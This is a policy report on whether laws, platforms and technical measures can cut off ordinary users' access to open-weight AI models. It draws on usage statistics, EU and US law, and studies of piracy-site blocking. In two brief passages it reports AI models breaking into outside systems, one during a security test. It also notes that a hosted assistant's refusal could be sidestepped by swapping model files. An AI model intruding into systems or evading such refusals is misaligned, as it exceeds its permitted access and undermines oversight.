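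Agents could go further by running commands instead of explaining them. Portable Computer runs them in its sandbox, which protects the rest of the computer but may also prevent the agent from changing the setting that needs repair. An agent with full access to the machine could change the setting, but a beginner would have to trust the agent with everything else on the disk.

A local assistant also can't repair a fault that stops it from starting. The user then needs a second assistant, most likely a hosted one, and its provider could make it refuse to help install a withdrawn model. That refusal would be a weak barrier, because installing a withdrawn model takes the same steps as installing a permitted one. The user could ask for help with the permitted one and then swap the files.

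AI help will probably remove most of the remaining set-up difficulty for people who already own a suitable machine. It cannot add memory to a laptop or make a small model reliable on long tasks. It also doesn't help people who don't know they can run a model at home, which seems to be most people.

### How many people run open-weight models?

The best survey evidence comes from the Czech Republic, where the polling agency STEM/MARK questioned 506 adult internet users in July 2026. MAM's *Dvě třetiny uživatelů AI nevědí o možnosti lokálního provozu* (2026) reports that, of the 332 who used AI tools, only 34 per cent knew that some of these tools can run on a person's own computer. Only 9 per cent said they used them that way, compared with 18 per cent of those who used AI every day. Local users were more likely to be male, to be younger and to use AI for technical work such as programming.

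Nine per cent of 332 is about 30 people, so from sampling error alone the true share could be anywhere from 6 to 12 per cent. Some of the 30 may also have meant an ordinary AI app they had installed, which usually sends its requests to a server. Worldwide figures suggest that 9 per cent is too high, at least outside the Czech Republic. ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, according to TVN24's *Już nie moda, a trend. Ponad miliard tygodniowo*. If 9 per cent of them ran local models, that would be 90 million people, about ten times as many as use Ollama.

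Ollama had 8.9 million monthly users in July 2026, twice as many as in January. The company calls them developers. The figure includes people who use Ollama's cloud, so fewer than 8.9 million use it to run models on their own machines, but it excludes people who use only LM Studio, MTPLX or another program. The number of installations is a worse measure of how many people use Ollama. The Next Web reports nearly a million a week, or about 25 million in half a year at that rate, but Ollama gained only about 4.5 million monthly users in that time. Even if installations were slower earlier in the year, many were probably repeats or by people who soon stopped using it.

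NVIDIA counts more than 150 million of its graphics chips in local computers. The figure is for chips, not people running models, and many of the chips have too little memory for anything but a small model. Still, millions of owners could start using local AI without buying anything, and the withdrawal of a popular hosted model might give them a reason to.

Hosted use of open-weight models is harder to count, because people often don't know which model is answering them. The largest relevant figure is probably for Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's apps. TVN24 reports that it had more than a billion monthly users in autumn 2025, when Meta was building it on its Llama models. That figure includes people who used it only once in a month, and the version Meta ran on its servers may have differed from the one it published. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app, which also has a billion monthly users,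 run mainly on private models, so their user numbers mostly show how many people use hosted AI of any kind.

Token counts are a poor measure of how many people use open-weight models, because one company running agents all day can generate more tokens than thousands of people asking occasional questions. Peter Fenton, an investor in Ollama, predicts that open-weight models will generate the large majority of all tokens within 18 to 24 months, but that would not show how many people use them.

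The figures are too rough to give a ratio, but far more people seem to use open-weight models through a hosting company than on their own computers. Pressure on hosting companies would therefore affect many more ordinary users than pressure on the makers of local software, at least until some of those users installed a smaller model at home.

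## Can laws and platforms cut off the places where ordinary people get models?

A government that wants to restrict a published model has to work mainly through companies, because it cannot find every copy and most people get their AI from a company. Pressure on the companies that have many users and that a law can reach could stop most people from using a very large model, at least in the countries that applied it. It would do much less to stop people from using a small model that already runs on a laptop. The United States considered measures against Chinese models in 2026 but has not restricted the public's access to them.

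### What an order to each company could achieve

| Point of control | What an order could require | Users it would stop | Route that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download sites | Delete the model and its derivatives, and refuse new uploads | Beginners who get models through an app's menu or a well-known site | Saved copies, torrents, sites abroad |
| Hosted-model providers | Stop offering the model | Almost everyone who uses a very large model | Hosts abroad, or a smaller model at home |
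| Cloud providers | Forbid customers to run the model on rented machines | Small companies and hobbyists without their own servers | Foreign clouds, privately owned hardware |
| App stores | Remove apps that offer the model | Mainly phone users | The same service in a browser |
| Search engines | Drop links to the model | People who know its name but not where to find it | Links on forums and in private messages |
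| Payment firms | Refuse payments to sites and hosts that offer it | Customers of paid services | Free downloads, other ways of paying |

An order to a download site has to define which files it covers, because naming only Kimi K3 would miss its renamed derivatives. Section 1651 of the US Senate's defence bill attempts a broader definition. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), it would stop the Department of Defense from using models from ten named Chinese companies, and any model substantially derived from those models by fine-tuning, quantisation, merging or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). That may work for a military buyer, who can make suppliers explain where their software comes from. But Hugging Face would have to judge two million models itself, and a distilled model may share no weights with the original.

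Hosting companies are easier to cut off. Anyone serving Kimi K3 to the public needs many data-centre chips and enough paying customers to cover their cost, so the business is hard to hide. Few of those customers could run the model at home instead.

A cloud provider could forbid the model in its contracts and act on complaints. To do more, it would have to inspect customers' data, which businesses would strongly resist.

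Phone users depend on app stores more than computer users do, because Mac and Windows programs such as MTPLX come straight from the maker's website. Removing links from search engines doesn't take the model offline, and one forum reply can supply the missing link, as happened after Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5. An order to remove links would also have to cover AI assistants, because they too answer questions about where to find a model.

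Payment firms can make a site change what it offers without a court order or a new law, as Civitai's ban on models of real people suggests. A free model library can survive without card payments more easily than a company that must pay for dozens of chips.

### The EU's power to recall a model

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*). The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and it can back such a request with a fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

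The three measures are not equally useful for published weights. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* gives the Act's definition of making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A company's free download page probably qualifies, so the Commission could have the developer block European visitors or delete the page. In ordinary product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall is meant to get back what customers already have. A developer could ask everyone who downloaded the weights to delete them, but it could not check whether they did.

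Article 93 also applies only to providers. It does not mention download sites or hosting companies that have obtained the weights themselves, so the Commission would need another law to reach them. A hobbyist who reposts the files for free may not be engaged in commercial activity.

Timing is another weakness. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes an escalating process in which the European Commission's AI Office asks for documents, then evaluates the model, then requests measures. The unit that oversees the riskiest models is small, and one outside report recommended expanding it to at least 160 staff by 2030. The Commission calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps recalls for cases where talks are not enough. By comparison, people copied WizardLM 2 within hours. The EU's voluntary code for developers seems to reflect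 this problem. Özcan and colleagues point out that it concentrates on safeguards before release because monitoring open-weight models afterwards is so difficult.

### US export controls and published weights

American export rules cover private model weights but not published ones. In January 2025, the Commerce Department created a category called ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* explains that the rule required a licence to export these weights anywhere in the world, including weights trained abroad on computers built around American AI chips. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but as of July 2026 it had not removed the text, so it could still enforce it without issuing a new rule.

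That would not affect Kimi K3, because the category excludes any "published" model, meaning one available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the department's explanation that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks". A developer can therefore exempt a model from the rule by publishing it. The word "currently" suggests that the department might change its mind about later releases.

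Export controls are also poorly suited to this purpose because they restrict transfers to foreigners. Just Security argued that applying them to open models would force developers to check who their users are, which defeats the point of open access, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. Export controls can still affect Americans indirectly, as when Anthropic shut down two hosted models in June 2026.

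### Britain's offence of possessing an image generator

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates an offence covering tools made to generate sexual images of children, including copies on a person's own disk. Such a tool can be a program, a file or an online service, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says that ministers may permit organisations to possess these tools for testing, which would otherwise put them at risk of prosecution.

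Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* says the offence applies to companies as well as individuals, so a site that knowingly offered such a model would also risk prosecution. The Act was due to take effect on 29 June 2026, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). It is too recent for anyone to know whether fewer people now obtain these tools.

Of these laws, this one comes closest to putting a model out of ordinary people's reach through legal risk. It is easier to justify than a wider ban because the tools it covers have almost no lawful use. A general image model that can also produce abusive images, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, seems to fall outside the offence unless someone adapts it for that purpose.

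Extending the approach to a general-purpose language model would be much harder. Many people would have downloaded it legally, and some would have it inside an app without knowing. Lawmakers would at least have to give them time to delete it, and the police would rarely find out who had kept it.

### Are model weights speech?

An American ban on distributing weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. The nearest precedent concerns encryption. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export restrictions required him to get the State Department's permission to share it, and the department refused. According to Lawfare, a district court held that both the program's source code and the academic paper describing it were speech, and that the restriction on the paper was therefore an unconstitutional prior restraint (a ban imposed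 before publication).

The Lawfare essay argues that there is no general right to distribute model weights, because nobody can read billions of them the way programmers read source code. A second Lawfare essay disagrees, on the grounds that language models are made from expressive material and are themselves a form of "pure speech". If courts accepted that, the government would have to show a compelling reason for a ban and choose the least restrictive effective means. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that weights may have some protection but argues that safety laws can still be constitutional.

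It is still unclear whether courts will require free-speech protections in a licensing system for model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building them into any such system either way.

An order forbidding Hugging Face to distribute a model file looks a lot like a ban on publication, while one forbidding a company to run the model for paying customers looks more like regulation of a service. The company could reply that its service produces text. If courts treated the second order as regulation of a service, the restriction that matters most for very large models would also be easier to defend in court.

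### The dispute over Chinese models after Kimi K3

American officials were considering action against Chinese AI companies well before Kimi K3 appeared. In 2025, the Commerce Department examined adding several of them to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. By June 2026, a panel from several agencies had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

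Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within a day it passed Anthropic's Fable 5 to become the first Chinese model to lead a widely watched ranking of models for building websites, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* describes officials considering the Entity List again, along with public security warnings and limits on government purchases. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* also mentions a possible executive order.

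The argument was partly about copying. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's leading model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese laboratories (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026).

Few of these ideas would have kept ordinary Americans from getting the model. Purchasing limits apply only to the government and its suppliers, and people can ignore a warning. The Entity List restricts what Americans supply to a company, so it is unclear how a listing would apply to someone downloading a free file, although news reports said it would effectively block American access without a licence. A listing might still have frightened American hosts into dropping the model.

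Businesses objected quickly. On 22 July, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies published a letter citing a survey in which nearly half of the responding founders used open-weight models in their products. They called a ban a "tax on intelligence", as quoted by the Atlantic Council. The larger industry letter, which Microsoft signed, followed on 24 July. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counted 77 initial signatories, and more organisations signed later.

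OpenAI also signed, although two days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted closer scrutiny of open models. Critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned that such scrutiny could protect the largest companies from competition. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign.

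Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never asked for a ban. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be behind them. He supported mandatory safety tests, keeping advanced chips from China, and acting against large-scale distillation.

In August, Mark MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wrote in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the government's voluntary testing programme apparently excluded open-weight models. He argued that this made little sense, citing Meta as an example. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached an outside company's systems during a security test and altered them. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would exempt that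 version from the review.

By mid-October the government had listed no Chinese laboratory for distillation, according to Zhou. Congress was focusing on the government's own use of AI. The proposed China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them.

In November, the administration was considering a milder rule that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Officials had still not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, were all Chinese.

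### Would a ban stop anyone who matters?

MacCarthy argues for a US ban on dangerous models whose weights are public. Without some way for the government to restrict these models, safety tests would have no force, because a developer could fail one and release the model anyway. A ban could apply to download sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. MacCarthy expects that dangerous models would then go underground, where ordinary companies and users would find them as unattractive as stolen credit cards and other goods on the dark web.

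On this view, a ban can be worthwhile even if it is incomplete. Governments outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images even though some people break those laws. Most people do not know where to find an illegal supplier, would not trust one, and have something to lose if the police catch them. The cost of hardware is a further obstacle to using the largest models.

The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, thinks a ban would have almost the opposite effect. Because published weights spread around the world in minutes, bad actors abroad "would simply download them", while legitimate American companies and researchers would obey the law and lose access. He thinks a ban would certainly do harm and would bring almost no safety benefit.

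Other opponents also point to what lawful users would lose. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because hosted models had blocked the work. The Atlantic Council cites this as an example of risks that do not divide neatly between open and closed models. The case also shows that a ban could deprive defenders of a model they need. The Open Source Initiative adds that American researchers would find it harder to study models that everyone else could still use. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but expects restrictions to favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

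The two sides are partly answering different questions. MacCarthy is mostly concerned with ordinary companies and users, who depend on a few well-known services. Peng is concerned with determined people, who will look for another copy. A ban could keep nearly everyone from using a model without stopping any capable hacking group. Peng divides people into lawful Americans and bad actors abroad, which leaves out people with harmful intentions and little skill, who may live in the United States and give up when the app stops working.

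Peng and MacCarthy also have different bans in mind. Peng was objecting to a ban on all Chinese models, which would take away useful products whether or not they were dangerous. MacCarthy calls that "a terrible idea" and wants to ban only models that have failed a safety assessment, wherever they come from. Many lawful users could then switch to a model that had passed. But the government cannot identify which open-weight models would fail while its testing programme excludes them.

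MacCarthy overstates his case when he writes that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on a large company's servers. They could also use a torrent or a copy they had already saved, as people did with LLaMA, and a small model needs no server. Guns are an imperfect comparison because nobody can copy one in a few minutes for free. Peng's claim is too strong in the other direction, because someone who downloads Kimi K3 still needs hardware that can run it.

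The remaining dispute is over how much harm comes from people whom an inconvenience would stop, and neither Peng nor MacCarthy estimates it. Peng is right that a ban would achieve little if most of the danger comes from skilled groups. But if a model is dangerous mainly because it gives unskilled people abilities they lack, MacCarthy's ban would target the right group, provided that nobody repackaged the model for them.

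### Hosts in countries that do not join

MacCarthy thinks the serious enforcement problem is foreign companies and data centres that American law cannot easily reach. Just one foreign host could serve Americans through a browser. The government would then have to block the site or cut off its payments, and the host could change its address.

Blocking payments could badly hurt a foreign company that offered Kimi K3 to many Americans, because the company would need their money to pay for its hardware. Blocking payments would not stop a hobbyist who hosted a small model for free.

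The United States has some influence over foreign data centres because many of them use American chips. In November 2026 it issued rules restricting remote access to these chips, aimed at Chinese companies that train models on servers outside China (Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026)). It has also attached conditions to chip sales, including a January 2026 rule on exports to China under which cloud companies had to promise not to transfer weights trained on the chips (National Law Review). A similar condition against hosting a particular model would be new, and it would not bind owners of chips sold earlier without it or of chips made in China.

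China's cooperation would matter most, since its companies make the models in dispute. On 16 October 2026, its government proposed export controls of its own. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, they would cover core technology for models trained on "important data" that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten best. Kimi K3 is above the parameter threshold. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists a further threshold of 10^26 computing operations.

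China's proposed export controls would not take Kimi K3 away from anyone. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that the controls would not cover technology already made public through an open-source release, and that exports involving open-source development would get automatic licences once the company had registered them. Chinese companies could also keep offering certain AI services abroad through apps and websites. So if American hosts dropped Kimi K3, Americans might still be able to use it on Moonshot's own site.

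The draft could matter more for future models. It would treat deploying a covered model overseas as a technology export, which would give Beijing a say in where Chinese companies host their strongest systems. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that a requirement to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately, before the rules were final. The authors think officials want better information before deciding what to license. Public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November.

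A country that acts alone may also push users towards models it has even less influence over. An article in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would lead governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere to build on Chinese models. This argument is stronger against limits on American developers than against a ban that covers a dangerous model from any country, but such a ban would still need other governments to enforce it.

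MacCarthy and Amodei both conclude that the United States would need China's help. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because China would be threatened too. MacCarthy points out that the two countries already work together against child abuse networks and scam centres, and proposes offering access to the American market only to models that meet US safety rules. China's Commerce Ministry gives a compatible reason for its own draft controls, which is that non-state groups could use AI to attack critical infrastructure. But the draft exempts models that are already public, and a joint effort to limit access after release would have to cover those models.

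## What happened when other widely copied files were suppressed?

Courts and governments have tried to suppress pirated films, encryption software, a program for decrypting DVDs and designs for printable guns. Copies survived every time, but ordinary people sometimes used them less. The best measurements come from film piracy, because researchers could track what thousands of people did before and after a popular site disappeared.

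### Blocking one piracy site or many

In 2012, British courts ordered six internet providers, which had 98 per cent of the market, to block The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. Further orders covered 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The blocks didn't delete any films. The sites stayed online, and anyone could still reach them through a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country. The blocks therefore show what happens when only the easy routes to files are closed.

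*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) used data from a company that pays people to let it monitor their browsing. For the 2014 blocks, the data covered 24,620 people over seven months. The blocks applied to the whole country, so the researchers compared people by how often they had visited the blocked sites beforehand. If the heaviest users changed their habits more than light users and non-users did, the blocks were probably the cause.

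| Sites blocked | Visits to those sites | Visits to other piracy sites | Use of VPN sites | Use of paid legal sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | Down 80–95% | Up | Up | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Down 80–90% | Down for file-hosting sites, no fall for torrent sites | Up | Up 8% |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Down 88% | Down | No clear change | Up 7–12% |

The last column shows increases among people who had used the blocked sites. Most of those without a subscription still didn't buy one. The 2014 blocks raised their chance of starting one by only 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points.

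The 122 heaviest users in the 2014 data averaged 264 visits a month to piracy sites of all kinds before the blocks and 78 afterward, which is still more than two a day. The blocks may not explain the whole drop, since visits to the unblocked sites were already falling slightly, and the researchers make no claim about the size of that part of the effect.

The researchers think that blocking many sites worked better than blocking one because it made piracy more trouble. People who lose one site probably know another, but after losing dozens they have to find an unfamiliar one, learn to use it and risk getting a virus. Fear of the law seems a less likely explanation, because it should have reduced every kind of piracy. In 2013, visits fell only at file-hosting sites, which people often reached through links on the sites that had just been blocked.

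The study followed people for only three months after each block. It also came from a research centre that receives gifts from the film industry's trade association, although the researchers say they worked independently.

Some of the same researchers later found similar effects in India and Brazil. According to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, visits to legal sites rose 8.1 per cent after India blocked 380 sites in 2019, and 3.1 per cent after it blocked 173 more the next year. They rose 5.2 per cent after Brazil blocked 174 sites, but visits to unblocked piracy sites rose too, so blocking many sites at once doesn't guarantee that piracy falls. Smith, Danaher and Telang suggest in *Website Blocking Revisited* that each new round may also achieve less, because the remaining pirates are more scattered or less willing to pay.

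### Closing a site altogether

Megaupload stored files that its users uploaded, many of them pirated films, and reportedly accounted for 4 per cent of the world's internet traffic. On 19 January 2012, the US Justice Department shut it down and seized its servers. Unlike the British blocks, the shutdown removed the files themselves, some 25 million gigabytes.

*Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) compared online film sales and rentals in 12 countries to estimate the effect of Megaupload's closure. Before the closure, under 2 per cent of internet users in the United States visited Megaupload or its sister site in a month, compared with almost 17 per cent in Spain. Afterwards, sales grew more in countries where Megaupload had been more widely used. The researchers estimated that the closure raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent over the next 18 weeks. This is good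 evidence that some people switched to paying, but it doesn't show how many lost access to free films.

The closure also frightened Megaupload's competitors. Within days, two of them stopped letting people download files that others had uploaded, and many more followed.

Germany's closure of kino.to in June 2011 had much weaker results. Kino.to had 79 per cent of the German market for pirated video streaming, but it only listed links to films stored elsewhere. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) tracked the browsing of 5,000 people in Germany and 15,000 in France, Italy and the UK. Germans' visits to piracy sites fell by only 4.5 per cent relative to visits in the other countries. Kino.to's own users cut their visits by about 27 per cent, but most of them found other piracy sites, and there was little sign that they switched to legal ones.

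News coverage of kino.to's closure also drew some new people into piracy. People who had never used the site but clicked on news about its closure increased their visits to piracy sites by about 35 per cent. Most of the increase came from articles that named other sites or suggested that viewers faced no legal consequences. In the six months after the closure, kino.to's largest rival and a new site each took about a third of the market, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. In a separate summary of the research, Aguiar and colleagues describe the fall in piracy as significant but short-lived.

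A more recent study found mixed results from closing another site that only listed links. Brazilian police closed MegafilmesHD, the country's most visited piracy site, in November 2015. *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025) tracked 2,557 internet users from three months before the closure to three months after. The site's former users visited similar piracy sites 20 per cent more often, but they also visited Netflix 6 per cent more often.

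This study also found that a closure does not affect all ordinary users equally. Men, city dwellers and people in the professional class were more likely to move to other piracy sites, while women were more likely to cut back. Students and the unemployed were less likely to turn to Netflix, probably because of the price. The researchers could not tell whether skill, money or attitude explained these differences.

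### How long do the effects last?

The best evidence of a longer effect comes from *Controlling digital piracy via domain name system blocks* (Reis, Godinho de Matos and Ferreira, 2024), a study conducted with a telecommunications company in a country that had begun blocking piracy sites in batches. The data covered a random sample of 100,000 subscribers, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds*. Internet traffic fell among households that had used BitTorrent and did not noticeably recover in the following months.

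Searches for "proxy", "VPN" and "DNS", three ways to get around a block, jumped when the blocks began and then returned to normal. By then, the most determined users had probably learned what they needed. *The Impact of DNS Blocks on Digital Piracy Activity* (2017), an earlier version of the research, found that the blocks worked less well in households with teenagers. Even a household without technical skill may include someone who can find and follow a guide.

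The Dutch study *Baywatch* (2013) found that blocking The Pirate Bay in the Netherlands had no lasting effect on the share of people downloading illegally. Joost Poort, one of the researchers, told TorrentFreak (2014) that getting round the block took knowledge "no more advanced than the knowledge required to download from illegal sources". Users often needed only a new bookmark. The Dutch result fits the British one from 2012, when the courts had also blocked only one site.

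Evidence from Italy is harder to interpret. Italy has blocked thousands of addresses to stop illegal sports streams. TorrentFreak's *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite ‘Piracy Shield’ Blocking Efforts* reported a limited effect on piracy rates, but an analysis of internet traffic, covered in TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests*, was more favourable. The effect is hard to judge partly because blocked sites move to new addresses. When a University of Padua professor also counted visits to those addresses, the results suggested that earlier Italian blocks might have been counterproductive, TorrentFreak reported.

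Blocking can also cut off services that have nothing to do with piracy. A 2026 report by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, describes an Italian block that made Google Drive unavailable and a Spanish one that affected more than 3,000 services, according to a summary in Univers Freebox's *Piratage en ligne*. The report attributes most of the recent fall in piracy to better legal services. Its funder owns NordVPN, which sells a way round the blocks, so companies with an interest in the answer have given money to both sides of this debate.

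### Encryption software in the 1990s

In the early 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein challenged these rules in court. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free email encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges.

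US export rules failed to contain PGP, but they did weaken the encryption that most people outside the United States used. American companies exported versions of their web browsers with weaker encryption, which a French student broke in about eight days in 1995. Foreigners who wanted stronger encryption could get it, but most people used whatever came with the browser.

PGP was also hard to use. In a 1999 experiment, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted email with it, and only four succeeded. The experiment was in the United States, where using PGP was legal, so the export rules cannot explain the failures.

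The government relaxed the rules substantially in 2000, after years of pressure from software companies that were losing business to foreign competitors. Use of strong encryption by non-experts then grew enormously because companies built it into products people already had. When WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption in 2016, its roughly one billion users could use it without learning anything new.

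### The DVD-decryption code DeCSS

Film studios encrypt DVDs so that only licensed players can read them. In October 1999, Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, published DeCSS, a small program that removed this encryption. The studios sued the American hacker magazine *2600*, and in 2000 a federal court in New York ordered it to stop posting the program or knowingly linking to copies elsewhere.

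When film studios went to court to suppress DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, many websites already had the code. It was short enough that people printed it on T-shirts. The studios also could not rely on courts in other countries. Norwegian courts twice acquitted Jon Lech Johansen, who helped write the program, in 2003.

Few ordinary people needed DeCSS, because other programmers built the same ability into free video players and DVD-copying programs with simple menus. American courts had more success against companies that sold such programs openly. In 2004 they stopped 321 Studios from selling its DVD-copying software, of which it said it had sold about a million copies. The company closed that year, but free programs from abroad remained available.

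Nobody seems to have measured how many people copied DVDs before and after the court orders, but copying clearly became easier. Interest later faded as people moved to streaming.

### The printable gun files

In May 2013, Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, published the design files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol made mostly on a 3D printer. Within days, the State Department told the group to take the files down while it decided whether publishing them broke export rules. By then, people had reportedly downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and copies were soon on The Pirate Bay.

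Very few of those downloads seem to have led to a printed gun. The Liberator fired one shot at a time, could break, and required a printer that most households didn't own. Americans who wanted a gun could usually buy a better one legally, and those who wanted one without a serial number could assemble it from a kit.

Printable guns became a more serious problem later, when good printers cost a few hundred dollars and hobbyists had published better designs. Police in the United States and Europe have since seized growing numbers of these guns. The order against the files therefore had little to do with how much non-experts used them. Use was low while the files were already easy to find, and it grew when printers became cheaper and the guns more useful. Since 2020, American rules have required a licence to post ready-to-print gun files online, but foreign sites still offer them.

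### What decided the outcomes

The number of sources that closed at the same time made the clearest difference. British users easily replaced The Pirate Bay but had more trouble when dozens of sites disappeared together. The sources' contents also mattered, because a list of links, which is what kino.to's competitors replaced, is much easier to replace than Megaupload's files. Danaher and colleagues' review of earlier research describes a similar result for books. When a private company got websites to remove pirated e-books and search engines to drop the links, sales of those titles rose by 15 per cent.

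Legal alternatives gave people a reason to stop looking for pirated copies. Netflix had been in Britain for only a few months when the courts blocked The Pirate Bay, and was much more popular by 2014, which may account for some of the difference between the two blocks. Quintais and Poort (2019), in *The Decline of Online Piracy*, argue that markets, rather than enforcement, drive piracy down. But the subscriber study found less BitTorrent traffic without any clear increase in the paid services it measured, so some people seem to give up without finding a legal substitute they want.

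PGP encryption software and the Liberator, a 3D-printed gun, were hard for non-experts to use, and this limited their use more than any order did, but only until they became easier. Encryption became easy when products had it built in, and copying DVDs became easy with a program that had a few buttons. Printing guns became easier when printers got cheaper, a change no software developer could have made.

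Fear of punishment can also reduce piracy, at least for a while. Danaher and colleagues cite research on a 2009 Swedish law that made it easier to take individual pirates to court. Music sales rose by 36 per cent for six months, then returned to normal when enforcement proved lax. Threats of lawsuits in the United States also made people share fewer music files, although most of the files remained available. None of the orders against PGP, DeCSS or the Liberator gave ordinary users much reason to expect punishment.

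Agreement between governments mattered most when distributing a file depended on a company. American officials could seize Megaupload's servers with help from other countries, while Norway's courts refused to punish DeCSS's author. Domestic internet providers carried out the British blocks, so the blocks needed no foreign cooperation but affected only people in Britain.

### How closely do AI models resemble these files?

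Very large models should be easier to suppress than any of these files. At 100 megabits a second, a 2 GB film takes less than three minutes to download and Qwen 3.8 27B takes about 24 minutes. Kimi K3 takes almost 35 hours, and few households could afford the computers to run it. Fewer volunteers will store and share a file that big.

A hosting service for Kimi K3 resembles Megaupload because people have to return to it for every request and a replacement would need expensive equipment. The piracy studies suggest that closing one host would mostly send its customers to other hosts, but that closing most hosts at once could reduce use considerably. They also suggest that some people would first learn of the model from the news coverage.

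Blocking works less well against a small model that runs at home than against pirated films, because someone who pirates films meets the block every time they want a new one, while someone who wants a model needs to get past it only once. Suppose, for illustration, that a block stops four attempts out of five. Someone looking for ten films would get two on average. Someone who made ten independent attempts to download one model would have an 89 per cent chance of getting it (1 − 0.8^10), and could then use it offline for as long as their computer lasted. Many people would give up before the tenth attempt, but those who succeeded would have the model permanently, so small models are more like DeCSS than like pirated films.

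Most users would accept a legal chatbot as a substitute, because they want help with things like homework or spreadsheets. The users who matter most for safety want instructions that every legal chatbot refuses to give, so they have no legal substitute. The piracy studies measured people who wanted films, nearly all of which they could also buy, so their estimates may overstate how well suppression would work on people with harmful purposes.

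The release of new models makes the comparison even less favourable. Viewers want a particular film, so a studio that suppresses copies of it doesn't have to worry that another film will replace it, but someone who can't get one capable model can use another. Similarly, the government acted against the Liberator, a printable gun, but people later made newer and better designs in larger numbers.

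## Can models or chips be built so that access can be withdrawn later?

A developer could make a future model easier to withdraw by encrypting its weights, or less dangerous to leave in circulation by keeping certain knowledge out of it. Neither approach affects unencrypted files that people have already downloaded. Controls built into chips could in principle affect an old model too, because its users still need hardware to run it, but only on machines with those chips.

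| Proposal | Model that is already public | Next model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | No effect | Every copy starts without the knowledge |
| Safeguards trained to survive retraining | No effect | Delays people who want to remove them |
| Worst-case test before release | Shows how dangerous it is but cannot recall it | Can stop or postpone the release |
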